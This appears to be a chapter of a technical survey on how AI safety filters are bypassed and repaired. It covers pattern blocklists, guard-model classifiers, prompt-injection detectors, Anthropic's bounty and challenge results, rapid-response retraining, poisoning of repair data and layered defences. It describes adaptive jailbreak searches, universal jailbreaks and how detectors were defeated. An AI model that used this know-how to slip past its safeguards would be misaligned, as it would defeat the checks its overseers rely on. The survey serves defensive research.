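How hard it is to bypass a pattern filter for the first time depends mostly on whether the attacker needs the listed item itself. Where a paraphrase or near-copy will do, a bypass can take no effort, as with Copilot, where it happened without any attacker. Lists of forbidden commands in coding agents were also easy to get round. Information Security Buzz reported in 2025 that researchers had found at least four ways past Cursor's list and that its developers would withdraw it. Vendors have since turned to sandboxes that limit what any command can reach, as in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, and to learned classifiers that check each action, as in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The first bypass is hard only where the attacker needs something very close to the listed item and has to practise on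 the live system, as with PDQ when queries are limited.

How many of the filter's entries a bypass gets past depends on what the filter missed. A disguise that the normalisation step doesn't undo tends to work for the whole list, which makes it a universal jailbreak against the filter, provided the model can still understand the request. A paraphrase gets past far fewer entries. For example, the customer who asks about the new almond sweet gets past the entry for Project Marzipan, but will need a new paraphrase for the next secret.

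Bypasses also carry over from one filter to another. One of the winning attack teams in the SaTML contest used a single approach against many defences and adapted it only for the harder ones. Another team, WreckTheLine, also started from one approach but adapted it to each defence. Contestants had correctly assumed that other teams would build defences much like their own. The 5,461 successful chats began with only 1,548 different opening messages.

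An altered copy of an image gets only that image past the filter, and the operator can add the copy to the list. But the program that made the copy can do the same for almost any other image on the list. Once somebody has written and shared the program, other people need only computing time to use it.

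## How hard it is to defeat a learned classifier

To defeat a learned classifier, an attacker has to find harmful texts that it scores as harmless, since it has no list of blocked content to steal. This can take a program about twenty attempts against some classifiers, mostly small detectors that anyone can download. It can take a skilled person thirty hours or more against classifiers that a company has built for a few dangerous subjects and keeps testing.

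### Known attacks and new ones

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models (downloadable language models trained to screen requests) on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the best overall, judged 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

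Those two figures aren't quite comparable, because the published set includes 500 harmless conversations and the new set has only ten harmless prompts. A guard that let everything through would score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one. The last two columns of the table therefore count harmful prompts only. They are ranges because they are calculated from Young's totals, which don't separate out the ten harmless new prompts.

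| Guard model | Right verdicts, published | Right verdicts, new | Harmful prompts caught, published | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
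| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest guards do get much worse on new attacks. Qwen3Guard goes from missing one harmful prompt in ten to missing about two in three. For the three weaker guards, most of the apparent drop comes from the different mix of prompts. Young says Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises best, but it catches only about half of the harmful prompts in either set.

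Developers may have trained their guards on the published prompts, or the guards may have learned the style of those prompts. Young suggests both explanations but can't tell which is right. The new prompts may also be harder for any filter. Many of them pose as ordinary business or research questions, and the guards misclassified the business ones 97% of the time. A filter that reliably caught these would probably block many real business questions too.

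Young also found that smaller guards beat larger ones from the same family, whereas Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more attacks. In the Llama Guard family, the smaller version did better mostly because it was stricter. It wrongly blocked about 36% of harmless prompts, compared with about 3% for the larger one. Sharma and colleagues instead compared sizes at equal false-positive rates. The ShieldGemma result is harder to explain, since both versions were about equally lenient with harmless prompts. But the smaller version's accuracy varied by 20.7 percentage points depending on how its instructions were worded, so the comparison may be weak evidence about the effect of size.

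Two guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it, one in 13.6% of its responses and the other in 11.1%. Young considers this worse than a miss. A user would see the harmful text only if the service displayed the guard's output, which it has no reason to do. But the service would still have to decide, without a verdict, whether to let the request through.

Known attacks also get past many filters. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran a static test of filters at their default settings, using more than ten published kinds of jailbreak. Llama Guard 4 caught 69–73% of the attacks, Prompt Guard 53–59% and OpenAI's moderation service 33–40%, depending on the model the attacks targeted.

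### Four detectors against an adaptive attacker

Young sent each prompt once without adjusting it, whereas Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks. Four of the twelve defences they tested were detectors for prompt injection. Three of these (Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard) are small classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and trained on harmless text mixed with known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google service. Contrary to some summaries of their work, Nasr and colleagues didn't test a regular-expression filter on its own.

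The experiment used the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates an assistant that handles email, calendars and travel bookings. In each of 80 scenarios, the attacker could plant text in material the assistant would read, and tried to make the assistant do something its user hadn't asked for. A search program had up to 800 attempts per scenario. After each attempt, it received the detector's verdict and confidence score along with the assistant's response. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant.

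| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median attempts before first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the search got past it in 71% of scenarios. PIGuard also cut the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed by almost half, and some of its resistance probably comes from blocking so much. Prompt Guard interfered little with ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks. In scenarios where the search succeeded, the detectors raised the median number of attempts by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.5. Even the largest increase, from 13 attempts to 46, is trivial for a program.

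The search's success rate also depended on the assistant. With GPT-5 Mini, it was 75% without a detector, 75% with Prompt Guard and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates.

They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, which drew more than 500 people. Contestants could see the assistant's reasoning and tool use, but they didn't know whether a detector was present. Together they defeated every challenge. On each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, only slightly more than the program.

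In most of the contest's paired challenges, a larger share of submissions succeeded with a detector than without one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% succeeded with Prompt Guard and 9% without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, who may have reused on one challenge what had worked on the other. Either way, the detector had no visible protective effect.

Some developers train a detector against simulated attackers, hoping to make it harder to defeat. Data Sentinel, a detector built this way from a language model, had reportedly missed almost no attacks. An attack program by Nasr and colleagues, which learned from its failures, got past it in every case and made the guarded model do another task.

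### Thousands of hours against Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's tests turned out very differently. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants received a description of the system but no scores from the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. The researchers offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in all.

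Participants had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reported jailbreaks worked on all ten questions, and nine worked on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, none worked on more than five. One had seemed to succeed completely, but they traced its apparent success to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

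This standard is much harder for the attacker to meet than the one Nasr and colleagues use, where an attack has only one goal. The prototype also failed when judged question by question, because each of the ten questions got a sufficiently detailed answer in at least four reports. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Some participants asked for something more innocent than the original question, and others got very long answers that scored well because of their length. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

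In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge to break a version of its classifiers that covered chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, so a five-day challenge would have made the classifiers look completely successful. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic announced prizes on the third day and eventually paid the four a total of $55,000.

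Anthropic points out that its challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, but on a live service it would change them if it saw someone making progress.

### The record of the successor

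Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise for each version of the newer system, with rewards of up to $35,000 and eight questions instead of ten. They count an attack as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, again with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. In the table, a universal attack is one that got answers to all eight. The attackers reported the hours themselves.

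| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

Red-teamers found one weakness in the final system in 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the four. This result is weak evidence for that ranking. At the first generation's rate of 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, red-teamers would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The combined results for the three newer systems are stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 weaknesses in 993,000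 attempts, less than half the first generation's rate. But Anthropic had replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards by the time it tested the last two systems, so these rates aren't strictly comparable either.

These results also don't show what the best attackers can do. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers also found a universal jailbreak against an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards.

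### Ten minutes or seven hours

One of those government teams works at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests the safeguards of several leading companies. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards provided.

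The Institute compares how long it took to defeat the safeguards of two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. On the first, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. On the second, experts had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Both times are for defeating the whole system, including the model's own refusals, and not only its classifiers.

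The Institute found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how hard it is to attack. Scores on the science test GPQA accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its filter hasn't improved along with it. The Institute attributes most of the differences to how much work a company has put into its defences and where it has chosen to use them.

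A single system can be much harder to jailbreak on one subject than on another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, Davies (2025) gives the time needed as five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also estimates that models anyone can download are about fifteen times easier to attack than closed ones. The Institute notes that whoever runs a downloadable model can switch off the filters around it.

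### Why small detectors fall so much faster

The small detectors and Anthropic's classifiers differ in many ways, and few experiments separate the effects of those differences. Training is the best-tested explanation. The experiments by Sharma and colleagues on classifier size and training data support it, but they were static tests. None of the studies here varied a classifier's training and then tested each version against an adaptive attacker.

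Thresholds presumably matter too. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in the strict prototype but found four in the later first-generation system, which refused far less. But the questions, rewards and classifiers had also changed. When Sharma and colleagues replayed the red-teamers' prompts, even fewer succeeded against the improved, less strict classifiers than against the prototype. This suggests that better training can make up for a looser threshold, although the red-teamers had never targeted the improved version.

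The search program that Nasr and colleagues used also had access to the detector's confidence scores, which an operator can withhold. Those scores can't fully explain its success, since contestants who didn't know a detector was there also succeeded. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack needs to learn only whether the filter blocked each attempt, but it sets off many flags along the way. Withholding scores may slow an attacker down, but it isn't enough by itself.

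Secrecy is a weak explanation for a similar reason. An attacker can download Prompt Guard and practise on it in private, but not Model Armor, and the two fell at almost the same speed. (The search program did get Model Armor's scores, so the secrecy was incomplete.)

On a live service, the operator can also ban accounts. Anthropic's final system refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted red-teaming attempts only from users who had more than one request in 20 refused. Someone practising attacks is therefore refused at least a hundred times as often as an ordinary user, which should make the account easy to spot, though an attacker can open new ones. None of these tests measured how much bans slow attackers down, because the organisers wanted participants to keep trying.

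The kind of attack may matter more than any of this. A prompt injection can look as innocent as the hidden line in the CV, but few innocent texts resemble detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. The closest test of this explanation is the Institute's comparison between subjects, in which the same model resisted attacks much longer on biological misuse than on other requests. However, developers have added extra filters for biological misuse, so the longer resistance may be due to those filters rather than the subject.

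### Cybersecurity and Claude Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic applied its classifiers to cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests look much more alike. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The classifiers block the first two. High-risk dual use includes looking for ways to break into a system, which security professionals routinely do for clients.

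Anthropic acknowledges that whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. A classifier can't determine either from the request, however well it is trained. Anthropic therefore expects to keep blocking these requests, including those from honest professionals, until it can limit access to people it has reason to trust.

The service doesn't always refuse outright. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that it passes flagged requests to a weaker model, at a rate of under 5%, and that vetted defenders can use a twin model with full abilities. That rate could be up to a hundred times the 0.05% of requests that the weapons classifiers refuse, if both figures count requests the same way. However, a weaker answer inconveniences a user less than a refusal does.

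Bansal also reports that an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence. The 2025 public challenge involved about 3,700 hours of testing and produced only one clear universal jailbreak, so a test less than a third as long could easily have found none.

It can also be hard to tell whether somebody has broken the filters. In June 2026, Anthropic examined examples from a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic added that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't switch off its separate safeguards. It is right about the design, but it was judging its own product when it assessed the examples.

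In a statement the following month, Anthropic (2026) called for a shared industry standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Such a standard would make the tests in this section much easier to compare, because a success can now mean one unwanted email, six answers out of eight, or nearly everything an unguarded model would reveal.

### How much work a bypass takes and how much it opens

The first bypass of a small detector takes an attacker very little effort. The search program needed a median of between 21 and 46 attempts, and people succeeded without seeing scores. For a heavily defended subject such as biological weapons, experts at the UK Institute needed most of a working day, and successful bounty hunters reported spending about 30 hours or more on the later Anthropic systems. These times come only from people who succeeded. In the public challenge, 335 of the 339 participants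 never passed all eight levels. On a less protected subject, an attacker may get past the same system in only ten minutes.

Most bypasses of Anthropic's classifiers opened only part of what the classifiers guarded. In the prototype test, more than 30 reports got a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four did so for the hardest. Of the 21 serious weaknesses in the four later systems, five gave answers to all eight questions. Blocking a few answers can matter a great deal if the attacker needs all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of $N$ steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers to all of them is

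$$0.6^{N}$$

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. The 60% comes from their most successful red-teamer, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across several reports. The estimate is optimistic for the defender, because an attacker who lacks one step can keep working on it or look for the answer elsewhere.

A universal jailbreak removes this protection. A bypass for one filter can also work on others. In Young's study, 291 of the 1,445 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guard models, so an attacker who practises on one downloadable guard has a fair chance against another. Attackers can also reuse bypasses that other people have found. The expert who needed only ten minutes on the first of the UK Institute's two systems used a vulnerability that someone else had already made public.

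## What happens after a bypass is found

Other attackers can use a published bypass, but the defender can also study it and repair the filter. The damage depends on whether the defender notices the bypass, how soon the repair works, and how many variations of the attack it stops. Neither kind of filter reliably detects its own misses. Once someone reports a miss, an operator can usually update a pattern filter sooner than a classifier, but a well-trained classifier learns to stop many more variations.

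### Noticing a bypass

When a customer asks the confectioner's assistant about the new almond sweet, the pattern filter finds no match and leaves the same record as it would for a question about opening hours. A learned classifier leaves a score. If the question scored 0.46 against a threshold of 0.5, an employee who sorts the day's messages by score will find it near the top of those that passed. But a well-disguised question might score 0.03 and be hard to pick out from thousands of harmless ones.

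Once a bypass is known, the operator can search the logs for earlier uses of it. A new pattern will quickly find every earlier message with the same wording. A retrained classifier may also find earlier attacks with different wording, along with some false alarms.

Large operators use other tools to discover bypasses, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists several. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards, when no user is waiting for an answer. Outside researchers can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hired firms watch public forums and black markets. These methods all work with either kind of filter, so how soon a defender notices a bypass depends more on the monitoring than on the filter.

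*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor monitors the live traffic of its own filter product. Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. To find harmful topics that nobody has thought of, a program measures how far each conversation is from the classifier's training data and groups the unfamiliar ones. It alerts a person only when a group reaches 30 conversations. This keeps the number of alerts manageable, but a single careful attacker might never trigger one.

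Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, an earlier system that retrains itself when it detects unusual inputs. It did not flag two new kinds of misinformation as unusual, so it never started retraining.

A bypass may keep working even after it is reported. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a researcher's claim that methods described in July for getting around Claude's protections still worked in December, and that Anthropic hadn't answered emails about them. This is one person's account, and it concerns the chatbots' built-in protections in general, not only their filters.

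### An experiment with both kinds of filter

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, directly compared how well the two kinds of filter recover from a bypass. They assumed every defence will eventually fail and measured how much protection each could regain after the defender had seen only a few successful attacks.

Peng and colleagues used six published kinds of jailbreak, none of which needs access to the model's internals. They attacked GPT-4o and two smaller models, each with Llama Guard 2 checking its inputs. For each kind of jailbreak, they built three sets of attacks from separate groups of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied the examples that the defender had noticed. The second applied the same kind of attack to new requests. The third used an altered version of the attack, to imitate someone who changes a method after it stops working.

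A handful of examples is very little training data, so Peng and colleagues had a language model write more. It received one observed attack, summarised how the attack worked, and then wrote a similar one for a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts for each kind of jailbreak. Some of the results no longer resembled the original, but both filters had to work with the same material:

- For the pattern filter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to write a regular expression for every observed attack and every variant. A program checked that the expression ran without stalling, matched the attack and didn't match any of a set of harmless prompts. If a check failed, the program told Claude why and Claude tried again, up to five times in all. The finished filter blocked any request that matched at least one surviving expression.
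- For the learned classifier, Peng and colleagues trained Llama Guard 2 further on the attacks and variants, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests. They then reset its threshold so that the system would refuse about as many requests as before.

There were between 5,000 and 6,000 attacks and variants for each protected model, so the list of expressions could contain thousands of entries. This test favors pattern filters much more than one in which an engineer adds a single line by hand.

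### How far each repair reached

With one example of each kind of jailbreak, both repairs, the regular expressions and the retrained classifier, cut the success rate of the same kinds of attack more than 15-fold, and the classifier cut it more than 240-fold. On altered versions of the attacks, the classifier still cut the success rate by 93.6%, or about 16-fold. The regular expressions also stopped some of the altered attacks, but they lost much more of their effect.

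The extra variants account for much of this difference. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the original and altered versions. When they added variants, using 1,000 attempts to generate them per kind of jailbreak, about 1.3% succeeded. The same variants roughly halved the success rate against the regular expressions. The regular expressions probably improved less because Claude wrote each one from a single prompt, so a thousand variants led to a thousand separate rules. The classifier adjusts one set of weights on all the variants together and can learn what they have in common.

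But not every learned classifier gets this benefit. Peng and colleagues also tried a much simpler one, which receives a numerical summary of each prompt and draws a single boundary between attacks and harmless requests. It too did much worse on the altered versions, and the extra variants only halved the success rate of attacks against it. The benefit therefore depends on using a language model with further training.

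Every repair made the system refuse more legitimate requests, but retraining the classifier caused the smallest increase. The classifier therefore beat the regular expressions on both kinds of error, so the comparison doesn't depend on the two having equal false-positive rates. The harmless test requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and other WildChat requests had been used to repair both filters. Peng and colleagues think this familiarity partly explains the classifier's result. They had also removed inappropriate content from the test requests, which probably left few of the borderline questions that filters tend to block by mistake.

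Peng and colleagues did not test the repaired filters against adaptive attacks. They chose the altered versions in advance, and they warn that attackers who know the repair method might design attacks around it. A newer language model might also write more general expressions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet could in 2024.

### Repairs on live services

Anthropic adopted the same method for the classifiers that guard against weapons requests. It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its prototype, which Sharma and colleagues had organised, and split them by date. It generated variants of attacks from the first half and trained a new classifier on them. On the second half, attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than one with alterations chosen by researchers, because the later prompts are what attackers tried next. However, these attackers were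 still adjusting to the old filter, so the test can't show what they would have tried against the new one.

The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, though putting it into service could take days. A pattern filter is quicker to change. A Red Hat (2026) tutorial starts with a filter made of one regular expression, which developers can set up and try on their own machines. But a difference of a few hours matters little if nobody notices the bypass for days. If attackers use a bypass 200 times a day and the operator discovers it after nine days, they will already have used it 1,800 times. A three-hour repair allows another 25 uses, and a ten-minute repair one or two. If the ten-minute repair stops only one wording, the attackers can switch to another, which the operator then has to discover too.

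Sangfor's repairs take longer because they include more checks. A person spends about two hours confirming the threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Software then takes about five hours to write some 4,000 training examples, three to check and select them, and six to train the classifier. Two of the six repairs that Ming and colleagues describe in detail needed another eight hours of training. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours in total, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system completed 14 of 15 repairs. The fifteenth was for an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over after the system failed twice.

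The table shows how well Sangfor's classifier handled six of these threats, in the order of repair. Three were new disguises for familiar requests, and three were harmful topics that the classifier had not been trained to recognise. The scores are $F_1$ scores, which combine both kinds of error:

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2c}{2c + m + f}$$

Here $c$ is the number of harmful requests caught, $m$ the number missed and $f$ the number of harmless requests blocked. A perfect filter scores 100.

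| Threat | Before any repair | Just before its own repair | Just after | After all six repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

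Each repair worked well against its own threat. The final classifier also scored between 92 and 97 on attacks it hadn't trained on, which Ming and colleagues reproduced from published research on the same three disguises. But the repairs did little against threats that hadn't yet been addressed. For example, five earlier repairs raised the score on the third disguise only from 58.0 to 68.7. Anthropic is more hopeful that defending against one category of jailbreak can protect against new ones, citing experiments by Sharma and colleagues. Both may be right about their own systems, because Sangfor's classifier is small and Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generalised better.

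In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls after learning of their report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique. The model was unavailable for almost three weeks, but this doesn't show how long the repair took, because the delay also depended on the government.

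### Whether a repair reopens old gaps

Adding an entry to a blocklist never reopens an old gap. Let $C(L)$ be the coverage of a list $L$. After the operator adds an entry $\ell$:

$$C(L) \subseteq C(L \cup \{\ell\})$$

With the new entry, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, so the entry can't correct a false positive. To do that, the operator has to narrow or delete an old entry, which can open a gap. For example, the confectioner could help the parent with the marzipan animals by exempting messages that mention a school, but a rival who wants to know about Project Marzipan could then get past the filter by mentioning a school.

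Retraining comes with no such guarantee, because it can change the classifier's verdict on any message. Sangfor reduces the risk by training each version from the same starting model on the examples kept from all previous repairs. It also tests each new version on every earlier threat, and trains it further before release if any score has dropped by more than five points. After all six repairs, no threat's score was more than 0.6 points below its level just after that threat's own repair. But the test allows drops of up to five points, so a new release could still make an old attack somewhat easier.

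Classifiers can also get worse when nobody changes them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector trained on one month of labelled conversations, whose performance declined over the next nine months as attackers moved to new jailbreaks. Weekly human labelling is expensive, so the researchers retrained the detector on its own verdicts. A detector that misses a new attack could then learn to treat it as harmless, but the researchers found that this didn't happen, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up.

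Deliberate interference with the repair process is a greater danger. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers who adapt to this process can corrupt only 1% of the classifier's training data and make the retrained classifier block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Sangfor still requires a person to confirm each threat before a repair begins. Ming and colleagues defend this requirement partly as protection against such poisoning.

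Some systems avoid retraining by storing known attacks and consulting them when a new request arrives. Chang and colleagues built one that searches for new jailbreak collections and research papers at an interval the operator chooses, such as a week or a month. Peng and colleagues tested a simpler one, which gives Llama Guard 2 the five stored attacks most similar to each request. It handled altered attacks better than the regular expressions but not as well as the retrained classifier.

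### False alarms after a repair

A long blocklist can become a problem even if each entry is nearly harmless. The false-positive rate of the whole list is at most the sum of the rates of its entries:

$$\text{FPR}(L) \le \sum_{\ell \in L} \text{FPR}(\ell)$$

If 5,000 expressions each match one legitimate request in a million, and their matches rarely overlap, the list blocks about 0.5% of legitimate traffic, ten times the share of requests that Anthropic's final system refused. The expressions responsible are hard to find by testing, because an operator would need about 3 million legitimate requests for a 95% chance of seeing a single false match from a given expression. Reading 5,000 machine-written expressions and predicting what they match is hardly practical either. Short lists of keys or file hashes don't have this problem.

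Repairs to classifiers can also raise the false-positive rate. When Anthropic tested rapid retraining, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thinks more examples of harmless biology would help lower the rate. The new Fable 5 classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Speaking about other safeguards on the same model, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats.

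But retraining can also reduce missed harmful requests and false positives at the same time, which adding an entry to a blocklist can't do. Sangfor's original classifier blocked 67% of harmless requests written in the second disguise. After the repair, it blocked 1.7% of them while still catching about 98% of the harmful ones. On gambling, it caught 99% of harmful requests, up from 43%, and false positives fell from 18% to 1.5%. This was possible because the training data includes harmless requests in the same disguise or on the same topic, so the classifier can't succeed by blocking everything that looks similar.

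Correcting false positives alone can take longer than closing a bypass. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it expected that building safer, more precise classifiers would take too long. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules that describe harmful and harmless biology, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), about 85% fewer biology requests then went to a weaker model. The drop was large partly because the first version blocked so much. OpenAI could unblock the name "David Mayer" without retraining, but only by giving up whatever protection the filter entry provided.

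### Harm done before the repair

Fast repairs work best when an attacker needs many successful requests. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may not be enough if a single harmful answer can do great damage. For example, if a prompt injection empties a user's mailbox overnight, a repair the next morning can protect only other users.

Anthropic's plan for weapons requests assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In 2025 the company forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would repeatedly interrupt an attacker who needed regular help, but anyone who needed only one answer could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards protect less well against threats that require only a little guidance.

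Anthropic allows one to ten days for many changes to its classifiers, but weeks to months when an attack exposes a design flaw. The weakness that led Cunningham and colleagues to build the exchange classifier was a design flaw. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks therefore lets reviewers raise a rating when no quick repair exists. The rating otherwise depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

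## Whether using both kinds together closes the gaps

A pattern filter and a learned classifier together stop many attacks that would get past one of them alone, but determined attackers have still found ways past such combinations. Using both also blocks more legitimate requests than using either alone. An operator may want both if one successful attack can do serious harm before anyone repairs the filter.

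### Two filters that err for different reasons

The argument for layered defence is that the two kinds of filter make different mistakes. The confectioner's pattern filter misses the question about the new almond sweet, but the learned classifier scores it 0.74 and blocks it. The classifier might miss a question in Bengali, as some classifiers did when Wang and colleagues tested them, but the pattern filter blocks it if it contains the words "Project Marzipan". Disguising a text to get it past one filter can even cause the other to catch it, if the disguise makes the model's answer look odd.

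Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks and the service blocks whenever either one objects. An attack then gets through only if both filters miss it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If the misses are independent, the second filter misses 10% of what the first one missed, so 1% of attacks get through. If it misses six in ten of them, 6% get through. Out of 10,000 attacks, that is the difference between 100 and 600. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the overlap as a correlation $\rho$. For miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the share that both filters miss is

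$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If each filter misses 10% of attacks, their joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times $\rho$, the correlation between their misses. A joint miss rate of 6% therefore means a correlation of about 0.56, and the pair still misses fewer attacks than either filter alone. A second filter adds nothing only if it misses every attack that the first one misses.

Using two filters together can increase false positives, because a legitimate request is refused if either filter flags it. Two filters that each have a false-positive rate of 1% will together refuse between 1% and 2% of legitimate requests. The figure is close to 2% if the filters flag requests for unrelated reasons, so the pairs that complement each other best against attacks may also refuse the most legitimate requests. A fair test of such a pair would compare it with a single classifier whose threshold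 is low enough to refuse 2% of legitimate requests as well.

The operator could instead block only what both filters flag. If the filters' errors were independent, the false positive rate would fall to 0.01%, but 19% of attacks would get through.

### How often rules and judges miss the same thing

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap for filters that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before it takes them. The pattern filter had 174 regular expressions, and the learned classifiers were four language models used as judges. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 were ones that should be blocked. The table shows two of the pairs.

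| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The pattern filter's misses were nearly independent of the judge's. The two judges shared about half of their misses, close to the six in ten in the example above.

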